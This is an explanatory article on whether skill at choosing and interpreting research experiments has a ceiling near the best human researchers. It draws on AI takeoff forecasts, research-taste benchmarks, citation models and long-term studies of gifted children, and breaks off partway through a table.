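# Whether skill at research judgement has a ceiling near the best human performance

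## What is research judgement, and what would it mean for it to have a ceiling?

Research judgement, also known as research taste, is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing correct conclusions from the results. Researchers have long used the word "taste" loosely to describe each other, but more recently forecasts of artificial intelligence have treated it as a quantity. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over building and running experiments first and choosing them later, and in their models the pace of progress after that depends heavily on how good the choosing can get. An AI system that matches the best human researchers will gain little by improving further if those researchers already choose about as well as anyone could, but the gain could be enormous if they fall far short of what is possible.

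Here, a ceiling is a level of performance that further ability cannot improve on. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a team at an AI company wants a small language model to get better at arithmetic. The team comes up with three things to try: adding more worked sums to the training data, changing how numbers are split into pieces the model can read, and training for longer. It has enough machines for only one of these this week, so it ranks them and picks the worked sums. An engineer writes the code, prepares the data, runs the experiment and watches for crashes. The model's score rises from 61 to 64 per cent, and someone has to interpret the result. The model could have really improved, the rise could be luck, or some of the test questions could have slipped into the training data. The team then decides whether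 to repeat the run, enlarge it or drop the idea, and the loop starts again.

Research judgement covers thinking up experiments, ranking them, interpreting their results and deciding what to do next, while implementation covers building and running them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a companion to their AI 2027 scenario, makes much the same distinction. It uses "experiment selection" for thinking up, ranking and interpreting experiments, and "experiment implementation" for coding, running and monitoring an experiment already chosen. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. One of its examples of a task that needs taste is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for refining a model after its main training.

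Researchers spend much less of their working week on judgement than its importance would suggest. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that this work takes little time. All eight, including the senior ones, spent their time mostly on coding and debugging.

The boundary is unclear in places. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research as small loops inside bigger ones, where an engineer thinks of a feature, drafts it, runs it, looks at the result and thinks again. Someone who stops a doomed run after an hour is monitoring it, but is also judging what they would learn from the remaining hours. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, counts debugging as an exercise of taste, though the *Takeoff Forecast* scheme would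 class it as implementation. Nanda defines taste broadly, as the intuition and good sense that guide a researcher through any open-ended decision, including which finding in a messy set of results is worth telling people about.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a standard test of AI systems' research taste, measures judgement separately from coding skill by splitting the work between two agents. The "Researcher", either the AI system under test or a human expert, describes experiments in words and reads reports on them. The "Coder", the same AI model in every run, writes and runs all the code. A Researcher's better result therefore comes from asking for better experiments and interpreting them better, not from better programming. The test leaves out a large part of judgement, choosing the problem, because the problem is fixed in advance.

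### Strategic and tactical taste

Strategic taste is skill at choosing a problem, and tactical taste is skill at choosing how to attack it. In the arithmetic example, the team made a strategic choice when it decided to spend the year on arithmetic instead of translation, and a tactical one when it tried worked sums before a new way of splitting numbers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how far the AI company's own models have taken over its work, describes how staff are given more to decide as they gain experience. New employees get a task ("the export button isn't working"). More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and have to design the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

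Nanda separates tactical and strategic taste because feedback on them arrives at different speeds. Researchers usually find out within minutes or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may take months or years to find out that a problem was badly chosen. Someone who runs one experiment every working day gets roughly 250 tactical lessons a year, and perhaps one or two strategic ones. Nanda therefore expects strategic taste to develop more slowly, and thinks both kinds are mostly learned.

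Two tests from November 2026 suggest that AI systems, too, can have one kind of taste without the other, although the results differ on which kind. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents matched human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind them on concrete approaches. The tests used different fields and marking schemes, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. But they do mean that a ceiling on tactical taste, if there is one, need not be a ceiling on strategic taste.

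### Better choices as extra computing power

Machine learning experiments run on expensive chips, and no laboratory has as many as it would like. If a laboratory has enough chip time for ten experiments a week, the median researcher might choose ten that produce one useful result, while a better researcher chooses ten that produce three. The median researcher would need three times as much chip time to learn as much. The better researcher has a taste multiplier of 3, meaning they make three times as much progress as the median researcher from the same number of experiments.

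Forecasters single out research judgement because of its effect on the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that choosing experiments that are N times more valuable makes progress N times faster, regardless of the rest of the process. By contrast, they guess that superhuman AI coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but forecast only a fivefold speed-up of research as a whole, because people would still be waiting for experiments to finish and arguing about what the results meant. In AI Futures (2025), the group's later forecasting model, further improvements in coding also matter less and less once AI does the coding, because the project runs short of computing power for experiments.

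TasteVal measures the multiplier by comparing how long the best human expert and an AI system take to reach the same score on a single chip. If the expert needs 40 hours and the system needs 20, the system has twice the expert's taste. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that their experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means the system finishes in half the time on the same hardware, not that it could finish in the same time on half the hardware. A longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while a bigger cluster only adds experiments to each round. A large company running thousands of chips in parallel may therefore benefit more or less from good taste than the test suggests.

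### Measuring how far people differ

Arguments about headroom often start from how much humans differ, described in statistical terms. The median person in a group has half the group above them and half below. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit for how far someone is from the average. IQ tests, for instance, commonly set the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so a score of 130 is two SDs above average.

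Each SD on an IQ scale adds the same amount, while in a lognormal distribution each SD of the quantity's logarithm multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The table compares the two, using an invented factor of 1.5 per SD for the taste multiplier.

| Position | Share of people above | IQ-style score: each SD adds 15 | Lognormal taste multiplier: each SD multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1 |
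| 1 SD above | about 1 in 6 | 115 | 1.5 |
| 2 SDs above | about 1 in 44 | 130 | 2.25 |
| 3 SDs above | about 1 in 740 | 145 | 3.4 |

In the last column, the third step adds more than twice as much as the first, so the top person is far above the middle. The formula also has no upper limit, and it gives a multiplier of about 11 at six SDs above the middle, whether or not any mind could choose experiments that well. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a lognormal spread for the value of researchers' work inside a leading AI company. They admit that the lower half probably doesn't fit, because companies try not to hire people below a certain standard.

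### Three things called a ceiling

People who say that research judgement has a ceiling can mean quite different things by it.

A ceiling on research judgement may mean a limit on the skill itself. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who never makes a mistake cannot get any better. The equivalent in research would be someone who makes the best possible use of what is known before an experiment starts. Their remaining errors would be irreducible, because they would come from the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted.

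Or they may mean a limit on what the skill can achieve. In the laboratory with ten experiments a week, a researcher whose every choice is useful has a multiplier of 10, and better judgement can't raise that if all useful experiments are equally informative. The multiplier can go higher only if a better judge thinks of experiments more informative than any the typical researcher would have come up with, so the benefit depends on the quality of the ideas as well as on choosing well among them.

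The remaining possibility is a limit built into a test. A pupil who scores 100 out of 100 may know far more than the exam covered. An Anthropic test of research judgement has a similar limit. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had gone off on a detour, and asked various AI models what they would have done next. A separate model that could see how each session turned out then judged whether the AI's suggestion or the human's was better. Anthropic's chart includes a "practical ceiling", the score of an answer by a model that had already seen the whole session. Once a system reached that score, the test could no longer measure improvement, though the system's judgement might still improve a great deal.

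Jaffe and Sherburn tried to avoid this problem in TasteVal by choosing tasks on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. Their main measure still has a smaller version of the problem. Once a system passes the best score of the human or AI run it is compared with, its multiplier depends on how quickly it reached that score, not on how much higher it went. They also report a second figure for the quality of the final result, which does reflect how much higher the system went.

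How a test of research judgement is scored matters as much as how hard it is. An AI system can beat every human on an outcome-scored test, which compares judgements with what later happened. On a preference-scored test, judgements are compared with human opinion, so the top score depends on how much humans agree with each other.

TasteVal is outcome-scored, because it measures whether the experiments produce a better result. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, is preference-scored, because a model has to say which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. At first the researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 77 per cent after the raters discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a clear gap between the two proposals' scores. A model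 that scored 85 per cent would show that it can predict a researcher's preference better than other researchers can, but not that the proposals it picked were better.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues gave models the literature as it stood in 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely they resembled what the same research communities published in 2026. The test is hard to classify because it scores proposals against a later event, as an outcome-scored test would, but that event consists of human choices. A brilliant proposal that nobody in the field had thought of would lose marks.

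### The rival answers

One view is that the best researchers are far below the ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better at experiment selection alone. A second view is that unpredictability sets the limit, because so much of what an experiment will show is unknowable beforehand that a perfect judge would beat a good one by only a little. Morris (2026), in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, illustrates this view with a paper in which the AI researcher Noam Shazeer offered no explanation for why some new network designs worked and credited "divine benevolence". A third view is that experience sets the limit. *Research is exploration* argues that taste comes from contact with experiments and is not a general capacity, so even a very fast thinker would have to wait for results to learn from. A fourth view is that humans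 are already close to the practical limit of intelligence in general, which would leave little room above the best of them in judgement or any other kind of thinking.

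## How much better are the best researchers than the typical one?

The AI 2027 forecasts take their estimate of the gap between the best and typical researchers from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research judgement alone, without engineering skill, it was 3.25 times.

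Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed an overall gap of 4 times before they saw the answers, lower than the 6.25 times estimated by the friends they surveyed. Dividing 6.25 by 3.25, the estimated gap in research judgement, leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else. The respondents apparently thought the best people stand out more in choosing and interpreting experiments than in building them.

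This evidence is weak. With eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so one changed answer could move it noticeably. Friends of the forecasters probably share some of their views about AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also only paraphrase the question, and their paraphrase doesn't define "good".

The scenario is also hard to imagine accurately. In a real company, the median researcher borrows a lot of judgement from better colleagues. If the best person on a team suggests which experiments to run, everyone's results improve and the gap between individuals looks small. But if that person leaves, the whole team gets worse. A respondent thinking of this will give a large number that partly reflects the value of having someone good to follow.

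Real companies already employ some of their best people, so they would gain less than 6.25 times by raising everyone to that level. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that replacing today's mix with only the best researchers would cover half the gap in multiplicative terms, which gives 2.5 times (the square root of 6.25).

The gap would be much wider across the whole field, because AI companies hire selectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. Multiplying by 3.25 gives the best company researcher about 10 to 33 times the research taste of the worldwide median. The survey didn't compare company researchers with the whole field, so this range is based partly on the forecasters' own impressions.

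### The gap per standard deviation

A ratio between the best researcher and the median one means little unless we know how rare the best one is, because the best of a thousand people is usually much more exceptional than the best of ten. The same group's later AI Futures Model therefore specifies the rarity, giving a researcher at the 99.9th percentile (the top one in a thousand) 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. On a bell curve, that researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

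If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor *f*, then *f* multiplied by itself 3.1 times must equal 3.7:

*f* = 3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53

A researcher one SD above the median would then make about 1.5 times as much progress from the same experiments.

The survey figure can be converted in the same way if we assume a company size. The best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 SDs above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so a gap of 3.25 times is a factor of 1.60 per SD in the smaller group and 1.44 in the larger one. The difference matters more towards the top. At 3.1 SDs, a factor of 1.44 gives 3.1 times the median, while 1.60 gives 4.3 times.

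The same forecasters produced the survey and the model, so the two aren't independent estimates. They say in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, that data support only some of its numbers and the rest are intuitive guesses. The group has surveyed twelve people on the separate question of whether the factor stays constant near the top.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

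Records of scientists' output show a wider spread. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted the papers and patents of research staff at several institutions and found that output was roughly lognormal. Most people produced little, and the most productive produced ten times the average or more.

One of Shockley's explanations was that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. They must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, send the paper to a journal, and persist with any changes the journal requests. Shockley supposed that a person's rate of publication is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each hurdle. Someone 50 per cent better than average at all eight would therefore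 publish 1.5⁸, or almost 26, times as much as the average person.

Of these hurdles, thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop clearly test research judgement, while writing and dealing with journals mostly don't. The table shows how much of the total advantage comes from the three that test judgement.

| Advantage at each hurdle | Three judgement hurdles | All eight hurdles |
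|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 2.0 times | 6.0 times |
| 50% | 3.4 times | 25.6 times |

On this model, a researcher who publishes 26 times as much as a colleague may have only about 3.4 times the judgement. That this is close to the survey's 3.25 is an accident, because the 50 per cent is an arbitrary choice. But the table does show how a very wide spread in output can come from a much narrower spread in judgement. Someone with superb judgement can also publish nothing, if they never send anything to a journal.

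Shockley's model produces a lognormal spread because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent contributions tends towards a bell curve. Suppose one SD of skill at any hurdle multiplies a researcher's chances of clearing it by 1.2, and the eight skills are unrelated. The spread of the summed logarithms grows with the square root of the number of hurdles, so one SD of overall output is a factor of about 1.7. The most productive person in a thousand would then publish about five times as much as the median, or less than three times as much if only the three judgement hurdles varied.

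Processes other than multiplying skills can also produce a lognormal distribution. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into four families and link each to a different process. The lognormal's is "proportionate differentiation", in which people move apart by percentages rather than fixed amounts. For example, if each success raised a researcher's budget for the next year by 10%, the researcher would pull ahead by percentages without getting better at choosing experiments.

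Pay is also hard to interpret, because it can vary much less than output does. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the salaries of top AI researchers as a sign of how much researchers differ. But Shockley noticed that the best people in his laboratories produced many times more than the average while earning perhaps one and a half times to twice as much.

### Separating the scientist from the luck

Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same credit as a minor correction. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) instead measures each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. Its main results cover 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years.

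Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. There was no build-up before the big success and no lasting improvement after it. But luck and the number of papers a physicist wrote didn't fully explain their success. Physicists whose other papers were well cited also had better-cited top papers, and a model that gave every paper the same chance of success, regardless of who wrote it, couldn't reproduce this pattern.

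Their alternative gives each scientist a fixed personal factor, Q, and each paper a luck factor, p:

citations = Q × p

If two papers both have a luck factor, p, of 20, a scientist with a Q of 1.5 gets 30 citations and a scientist with a Q of 3 gets 60. Q stays the same for a scientist's whole career, while p is drawn again for each paper.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the variances of the two parts then add. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for the logarithm of Q and 0.93 for the logarithm of p. The personal factor therefore accounts for about 18 per cent (0.21 ÷ 1.14) of the variation in how well single papers do. Luck, which here means everything that changes from one paper to the next, accounts for the other 82 per cent.

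With the same luck, a physicist one SD above the median gets about 1.6 times as many citations as the median physicist (*e* to the power 0.46, where 0.46 is the square root of the 0.21 variance). One SD of luck multiplies citations by 2.6.

| Estimate | Factor per SD | One person in 1,000, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI company staff, judgement only | 1.4 to 1.6 | 3.1 to 4.3 times |
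| AI Futures Model, assumed taste | 1.5 | 3.7 times |
| Physicists, citations per paper without the luck | 1.6 | 4.1 times |

This striking agreement makes the forecasters' figure look reasonable as an estimate of a lasting difference between researchers. But a paper with four times the citations may be worth twice as much to the field, or a hundred times as much, and the slope would change accordingly.

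This much luck makes people hard to rank. With the variances above, if a physicist one SD above the median and a median physicist each publish one paper, the better physicist's paper gets more citations only about 63 per cent of the time. If each publishes twenty papers, the better physicist has the higher average log citation count about 93 per cent of the time. Even a physicist three SDs above the median would get fewer citations than the median physicist in roughly one in six single-paper comparisons.

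A single famous result is therefore weak evidence of ability. If a paper is three SDs above the average, with about 25 times the median number of citations, most of that success is probably luck, and the best guess for its author's Q is only about 1.8 times the median. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found the same division between luck and a personal factor in films, songs and books as well as scientific papers, and notes that a person's biggest hit can come from a lucky draw instead of a high Q. If the staff who answered the AI 2027 survey thought of the colleague behind their company's most celebrated discovery, they may have overestimated how far that colleague's judgement exceeds everyone else's.

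### How much of the lasting difference is judgement?

Sinatra and colleagues describe a scientist as picking a project at random and then improving on it by a factor of Q. The data can't show whether physicists differ in how well they choose problems, though the model, taken literally, implies that they don't. A physicist who always picked projects with twice the usual potential would get twice the citations on every paper, and their estimated Q would double. Skill at choosing problems could therefore account for a large or small part of Q.

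Q's stability makes it hard to equate with research judgement. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 physicists' careers and found that chance could explain the change in Q for 95 per cent of them. Neel Nanda and others think that researchers mostly learn their taste, so if Q measured judgement, it should rise with experience. Perhaps physicists do learn, but their old knowledge goes out of date about as fast as they gain new knowledge. Or perhaps Q mostly reflects things that don't change much in mid-career, such as where someone trained and how well known they are.

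Sinatra and colleagues say nobody knows how far Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of a research community, and that their equations would stay the same if it did. In *New study*, a Northeastern University news article about the work, Sinatra says Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives that person's output. Collaborators seem to be a smaller problem. Q changed little when the team left out individual co-authors, and the model still fitted when they divided the credit for each paper differently, although a whole department of good colleagues could still raise Q.

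Resources can turn a small early difference into a large later one. The sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency of success to bring more success the Matthew effect. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, which found that applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. The two groups were almost equally good when the funders chose between them, so most of the later gap must have come from winning.

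Computing power is the scarce resource in an AI company. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a leading AI researcher with a tenth of the usual computing power would work at about 40 per cent of the usual speed. On that guess, a researcher with ten times as much computing power as another would work 2.5 times as fast, even if their judgement were identical. That is most of the 3.25-fold gap attributed to judgement in the survey. Respondents were asked to imagine differences in skill, but they presumably drew on their experience of colleagues with unequal computing power, so their answers may partly reflect that inequality.

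Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, questions whether explaining citation counts requires a talent factor at all. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers. An older model based on this copying showed how some papers could become famous by chance, but it conflicted with the findings of Sinatra and colleagues. Simkin shows that an improved version could also explain the pattern they attributed to Q. Citation counts could therefore look the way they do without large differences in talent, although this doesn't prove that scientists are equally talented.

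Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate a lasting personal factor from temporary momentum. They studied programmers who publish free software packages, and measured each project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. If one success helps the next project by attracting attention, the help should fade over time. A lasting trait should make a programmer's first and twentieth projects resemble each other almost as much as the first and second. They therefore fitted this formula to the correlation between projects *k* steps apart in a career:

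*r*(*k*) = *A* + *B*ρ^*k*

The term with ρ shrinks as *k* grows, because ρ is below 1, leaving only *A*. The estimate of *A* was about 0.25, so a stable factor explained about a quarter of the variation in impact, somewhat more than the 18 per cent for physicists.

The lasting share of the resemblance between projects is much less certain. In the main analysis it was 19 per cent, and momentum made up the rest. But Ibrahim and Zaki had no data on dependencies for much of 2020 to 2022, and the estimates they used to fill the gap can look like momentum. Without those estimates, the lasting share rose to 35 per cent in one half of their sample and 100 per cent in the other. The lasting part includes a programmer's visibility and standing on the platform as well as skill, so Ibrahim and Zaki call it "positional advantage".

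Luck, money and reputation exaggerate differences in judgement, but other things hide real ones. Sinatra and colleagues' main sample leaves out physicists who left research early, just as AI companies' staff don't include the weak applicants they rejected. Q, which is based on citations per paper, also excludes projects that never became papers. A researcher with good judgement may drop a hopeless idea after a week, while a colleague spends a year on it and publishes nothing. This affects how many papers each of them writes, but not their Q.

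Including the number of papers makes the gap much larger. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, the logarithm of a physicist's paper count has a variance of 0.33 and tends to be higher for people with a high Q (the covariance is 0.09). Combining this with the variance of log Q gives 0.21 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.72, so each standard deviation multiplies career impact by 2.3. The top physicist in a thousand then has about 14 times the median physicist's career impact, compared with 4 times the impact per paper. Some of the increase comes from dropping bad ideas quickly, but some comes from longer hours, bigger teams and more money. Fourteen is therefore probably too high an estimate for judgement alone, while four could be too high or too low.

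## Does extra ability buy less at the top of the human range?

The figures for taste gained per standard deviation assume that a step up in ability brings the same percentage gain near the top as in the middle. But many people believe that, past a certain level, more intelligence makes no difference to what someone achieves. If the same is true of research judgement, and the best researchers are already past that level, then an AI system would gain nothing by overtaking them.

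The threshold hypothesis in psychology is the claim that IQ and creativity rise together up to a threshold and have little or no connection above it. The threshold is usually put at an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) traces the hypothesis to later researchers' misreading of the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for creative thinking but didn't guarantee it. Suppose people with an IQ of 100 score anywhere from 0 to 50 on a creativity test, and people with an IQ of 140 score anywhere from 0 to 90. Many people with high IQs would be uncreative, but the average score could still climb steadily from 25 to 45. Guilford himself looked for a threshold and found none.

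### Following gifted children into adulthood

A fair test of the hypothesis needs many people far above 120 and an exam hard enough to distinguish between them. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, got both by giving the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children of 12 and 13. Almost all had already scored in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school test. Their SAT maths scores were widely spread at 12, whereas by 17 nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum of 800.

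The table shows the first three groups, using figures from *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006). The third group's scores and doctorate figures cover only the people who scored at least 700 in maths.

| Rarity of the score needed to join | Children | Years tested | Average maths score (boys, girls) | Doctorate by about 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | 537, 505 | about 25% |
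| Top 1 in 200 | 778 | 1976–79 | 567, 519 | over 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 501 | 1980–83 | 729, 732 | over 50% |

Only about 1 per cent of Americans have a doctorate, which here includes degrees in law and medicine.

The more able groups also grew up later and in different parts of the country, which might explain some of the gap. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) therefore compared people within each of the first two groups, using 1,975 people. The top quarter had averaged 620 in maths at about age 12, and the bottom quarter 455. Some twenty years later, more of the top quarter had doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities, although everyone had started in the top 1 per cent.

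*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) makes a similar comparison of more than 2,300 people, this time ranked by combined maths and verbal scores and followed for over 25 years. Riot IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells intelligence tests, lists the ratios between the top and bottom quarters as 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents and 4.55 to 4.97 for publications. These are odds ratios, though the page presents them as how many times "more likely" the top quarter was to succeed. Odds ratios exaggerate that difference when an outcome is common. If 20 per cent of the bottom quarter had doctorates, for example, a ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47 per cent of the top quarter did, a bit more than twice as many. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities. If 4 per cent of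 the bottom quarter had a patent, about 11 per cent of the top quarter would.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scorers do better only because their scores get them into better courses. It used 1,586 of the participants and compared people whose highest degree was at the same level. Those with higher maths scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

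Things other than ability clearly matter too. Lubinski and Benbow report that 15 per cent of the study's top 1 in 10,000 had a patent, against 9 per cent of children with equally rare ability from a similar programme at Duke University. Among graduate students at the best American science and engineering departments, the figure was 27 per cent, and these students had chosen careers in which people often apply for patents.

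It is harder to tell whether extra ability adds less at higher scores. Between the first and second groups in the table, the average SAT maths score rises by nearly 30 points and the share with doctorates by about 7 percentage points. Between the second and third, the score rises by nearly 180 points and the share by about 19 percentage points, which is less than half as much per SAT point. But the gap between the first two groups is so small that chance could explain much of this difference, and the groups differ in more than ability.

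None of these outcomes directly measures research judgement. A patent also takes persistence and an employer willing to pay lawyers, and a child's SAT score measures reasoning, not skill at choosing experiments. The study is evidence about research judgement only to the extent that such judgement resembles general reasoning ability.

### Newer evidence on both sides

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* analysed four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain and found no level at which ability stops helping. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, only an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation in education, work, health and social life. This is strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120, which thousands of the participants must have exceeded. It is much weaker evidence about the extreme top, because a representative sample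 of that size contains only about five people from the top 1 in 10,000.

The best recent evidence for flattening comes from *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 9,358 students in Hong Kong a reasoning test and asked them to list as many uses as they could for an everyday object. The students averaged between 11 and 12 ideas. The researchers found a significant break at an IQ of about 102, but none at 120. Ten extra IQ points were associated with one more idea below 102 and only about 0.3 more above it.

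The gain above 102 was small but real, so returns diminished rather than reaching a plateau. The evidence for the break comes from a small part of the sample. The students' average IQ was almost 120, so if their scores followed a bell curve, only about a tenth were below 102. The model with a break was also only slightly better than a straight line by Chiang and colleagues' main measure of fit.

Listing many uses for a newspaper is also a very different task from choosing a good experiment. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* describes earlier research that found a threshold for creative potential but not for creative achievement, which kept rising even at fairly high levels of intelligence. Most people of reasonable intelligence may be able to produce plenty of ideas, while extra ability may help more with finding the good ones and making them work. That would fit both sets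 of results, though nobody has shown that it explains them.

Income gives mixed evidence. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) looked at 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. This doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay. If some men get the best-paid jobs through family connections, average ability can level off among high earners even though more ability raises a man's expected pay at every level.

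Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, tested both questions on similar Finnish data and found no plateau in either case. If anything, the relationship got steeper at the top. The note is preliminary and does not explain why the two countries differ. It also cites a Finnish finding, closer to research, that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

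### Twelve opinions about research taste

There is much less evidence about research judgement itself. The AI Futures forecasters surveyed twelve people to check their assumption that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. From the answers, they calculated the ratio of the taste gained per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher to the taste gained per SD between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean that gains do not slow near the top. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming the respondents were thinking of a group of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming a group of 100.

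Suppose the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the median researcher's taste. If every SD multiplied taste by the same factor, each would add about 44 per cent, and the researcher at the 90th percentile would have about 1.6 times the median's taste. An estimate of 2.5 times for that researcher would instead imply that researchers bunch together near the top, with each further SD adding only about 14 per cent.

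The drop from 1.01 to 0.95 is odd, because the top person in a smaller group is closer to the 90th percentile, so the same gain is spread over fewer SDs and the ratio should go up. The forecasters may have divided the two figures the other way round. Either way, 0.95 is no reason to think that taste gains slow down slightly.

Twelve answers are too few to distinguish a mild slowdown from a mild acceleration. If the respondents were a random sample of researchers, a 95 per cent range for the typical opinion would run roughly from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. Nobody measured taste or its SD either, so the result rests on impressions converted using an assumed bell curve. The survey does suggest that, on the whole, the respondents didn't picture the best researchers as bunched just below a ceiling. But people who have worked only with human researchers may not know what a ceiling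 would look like.

### How selection hides the value of ability

The threshold hypothesis has lasted partly because it fits what many professors see. In 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators wrote in the journal *Science* that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers. Benbow and Lubinski (2009), in *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development to the Longitudinal Study of Intellectually Precocious Youth*, reply that nearly all applicants to strong departments have maths scores close to the maximum. Scores that similar can't explain why some people do better than others.

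This is called range restriction, and its effect can be large. Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the top 1 per cent, the SD of ability is only 0.31 times as large as in the population. Even if each unit of ability is worth exactly as much as before, the correlation within this group falls to:

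0.5 × 0.31 ÷ √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.31²) ≈ 0.18

Within the top group, ability explains about 3 per cent of the variation in achievement, compared with 25 per cent in the whole population. Someone who studied only the top group could easily conclude that ability had stopped mattering.

Selection can even reverse a relationship. *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion* compared men's maths scores on the GRE, a graduate entrance exam, with whether they finished their American doctoral programmes. In engineering, the top quarter averaged 793 out of 800 and the bottom quarter 654, but the bottom quarter were more likely to finish. Being good at maths is unlikely to stop people finishing a doctorate. A student admitted with a low score has probably impressed the admissions committee in some other way, perhaps with research experience or determination,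 and those strengths may matter more for finishing.

Older tests of the threshold hypothesis were biased towards finding a threshold. Researchers split people at IQ 120 and compared the correlation between intelligence and creativity in the two groups. The upper group was usually smaller, narrower in range and less accurately measured, so its correlation tended to come out lower even if the true relationship was a straight line. Weiss and colleagues instead analysed the full range of intelligence in two studies, of 456 and 438 people, and found no threshold in either.

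Range restriction could also mislead a manager who compares only an AI company's own staff, because judgement may seem to matter little among them even if it matters a great deal across all applicants.

### Diminishing on which scale?

Ability scores have no natural unit. Nobody knows whether the step from IQ 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. Test designers convert people's ranks into scores that form a bell curve, so the steps are equal only by convention. Whether returns to ability diminish can depend on that convention.

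The table uses a single curve, in which each SD multiplies taste by 1.5. Each step up the curve corresponds to a researcher ten times rarer than the last.

| Rarity | SDs above the median | Taste compared with the median | Amount added by the step | Percentage gain from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 1.68 | | |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 0.89 | 53% |
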